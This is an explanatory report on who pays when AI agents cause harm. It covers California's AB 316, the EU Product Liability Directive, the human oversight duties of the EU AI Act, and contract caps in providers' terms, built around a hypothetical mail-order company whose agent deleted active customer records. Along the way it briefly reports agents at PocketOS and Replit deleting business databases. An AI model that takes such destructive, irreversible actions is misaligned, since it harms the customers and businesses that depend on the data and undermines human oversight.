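The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It would cover both the mail-order company and the builder of its agent.

The law removes an excuse but doesn't make anyone liable. The California committee found no case in which the excuse had worked. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, wrote that the bill wouldn't make it easier for injured people to prove their case. A customer of the mail-order company would still have to show, for example, that the company had been careless and that this had caused a loss.

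Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the original bill would keep out relevant evidence about how an AI had behaved. In September 2025, the California Legislature amended the bill to clarify that defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether somebody else was partly at fault. The mail-order company could therefore argue that the builder had made permanent deletion too easy.

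The company could also argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would treat a father and son as one person. This comes close to the argument that AB 316 bars, and its success depends largely on how precisely a defendant must have foreseen the accident. Yao cites the legal scholar Anat Lior, who suggests that courts could ask whether failures of the same general kind were foreseeable. The company would probably lose by that standard, because anyone could foresee that an agent with a delete function might delete the wrong records.

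### Europe's rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

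The directive lets people claim for injury, damage to their property, and lost or corrupted data, but not for data they use professionally. Companies can't claim at all. Someone whose agent deleted the family photos might therefore have a claim. The mail-order company would have none for its customer table, and the family with the nonrefundable flights would have none for the wasted money, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. The databases at PocketOS and Replit held business data, so it wouldn't have covered those losses either.

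In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove carelessness in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. National law therefore still governs most claims of carelessness involving AI.

### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with what companies must do before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for AI agents, so they come under the same rules as other AI. Its human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain uses in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. An agent that removes duplicate customer records isn't high-risk, but one that ranks the mail-order company's job applicants would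 be.

Singapore's framework is guidance, whereas the AI Act will impose binding duties on providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and on deployers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the duties for providers, and its *Article 26* page sets out those for deployers.

| | Provider, Article 14 | Deployer, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and understand its limits | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
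| Monitoring | Enable them to detect anomalies, interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents |
| Stopping | Enable them to override the output and halt the system safely | Suspend use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk |
| Records | No duty under this article | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

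A provider can build an oversight measure into the product or specify one for the deployer to carry out. The duties in Article 14 of the AI Act resemble the conditions that Passi and Singh set for a user to be in control. But making supervisors aware of automation bias may not help them much. Dissanayake and colleagues warned programmers that the automatic checks were incomplete, but the programmers still missed most of the silent defects. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

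A company also can't avoid the high-risk rules by putting a person in charge. The Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition of complying with those rules, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a provider that markets a system for general use without excluding high-risk uses will count as offering a high-risk system. In some cases, the provider's duties can pass to the deployer, as could happen if the builder had ruled out recruitment and the mail-order company used the agent for it anyway.

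These duties aren't in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

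A recruitment agent that reaches the market in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Builders often replace the model inside an agent, though, and the rules could then apply if a new model counts as a significant change. It may also be hard for agents to meet the requirements once they apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

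Since August 2026, providers have had to design new AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting, Mayer Brown reports. This could help outsiders who suffer a loss, because they would at least know whose agent it was. The Act punishes breaches mainly with fines and doesn't itself provide compensation, but a breach of its safety requirements might help a claimant show that a product was defective.

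### What the terms shift onto users

Contracts often decide whether the user, the deployer or the builder pays. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for what a dot buys, and Anthropic's terms limit what most consumers can recover to $100 or six months of payments. Business customers may not do much better. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that standard contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the mail-order company paid $200 a month for its agent, such a cap would limit its claim to $2,400 of a $50,000 loss, even if it could prove that the builder had been careless.

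The sixty customers never agreed to the builder's terms, so the cap doesn't bind them. Their simplest claim is still against the company that took their orders, because a seller that fails to deliver has usually broken the contract, even if it was careful. The company would have to refund them and could pass little of the cost on to the builder. Terms like these leave much of the loss with the principal, whichever theory of liability is better. Courts in some countries can refuse to enforce unfair terms, especially against consumers, but a small business often has less protection.

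### Losses that nobody clearly has to cover

Negligence law compensates people only if somebody was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate for AI agents if they still pose a risk to outsiders when everyone takes reasonable care. This could happen at the mail-order company. By the earlier calculation, a careful company with an automated reviewer could reasonably decide not to have a supervisor also read the deletion list, and about one clean-up in 5,900 would still delete active customers. If the builder had also tested its product properly, no one would have been negligent.

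The company's customers could still rely on their contracts, but people without one may have no claim. Suppose an accident like the one at PocketOS leaves a supplier without the van it had hired, and a caterer who depends on that supplier loses a job. The caterer has no contract with the rental business or PocketOS, and courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

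Even someone with a good claim may be unable to prove it, because the builder or deployer usually holds the logs. Yao would have courts count missing or incomplete logs against whichever company controlled them. A winning claimant can also go unpaid if the agent's operator has no money. For these cases, Yao accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund might work better than trying to establish fault.

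HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. At twenty clean-ups a month without checks, the mail-order company's average loss is $12,000 a year if the agent can delete records and $120 if it can only archive them. Liability insurance would cover only the part of the loss that the company owes to others, but an insurer that checked the agent's permissions could charge much less if the agent could only archive records.
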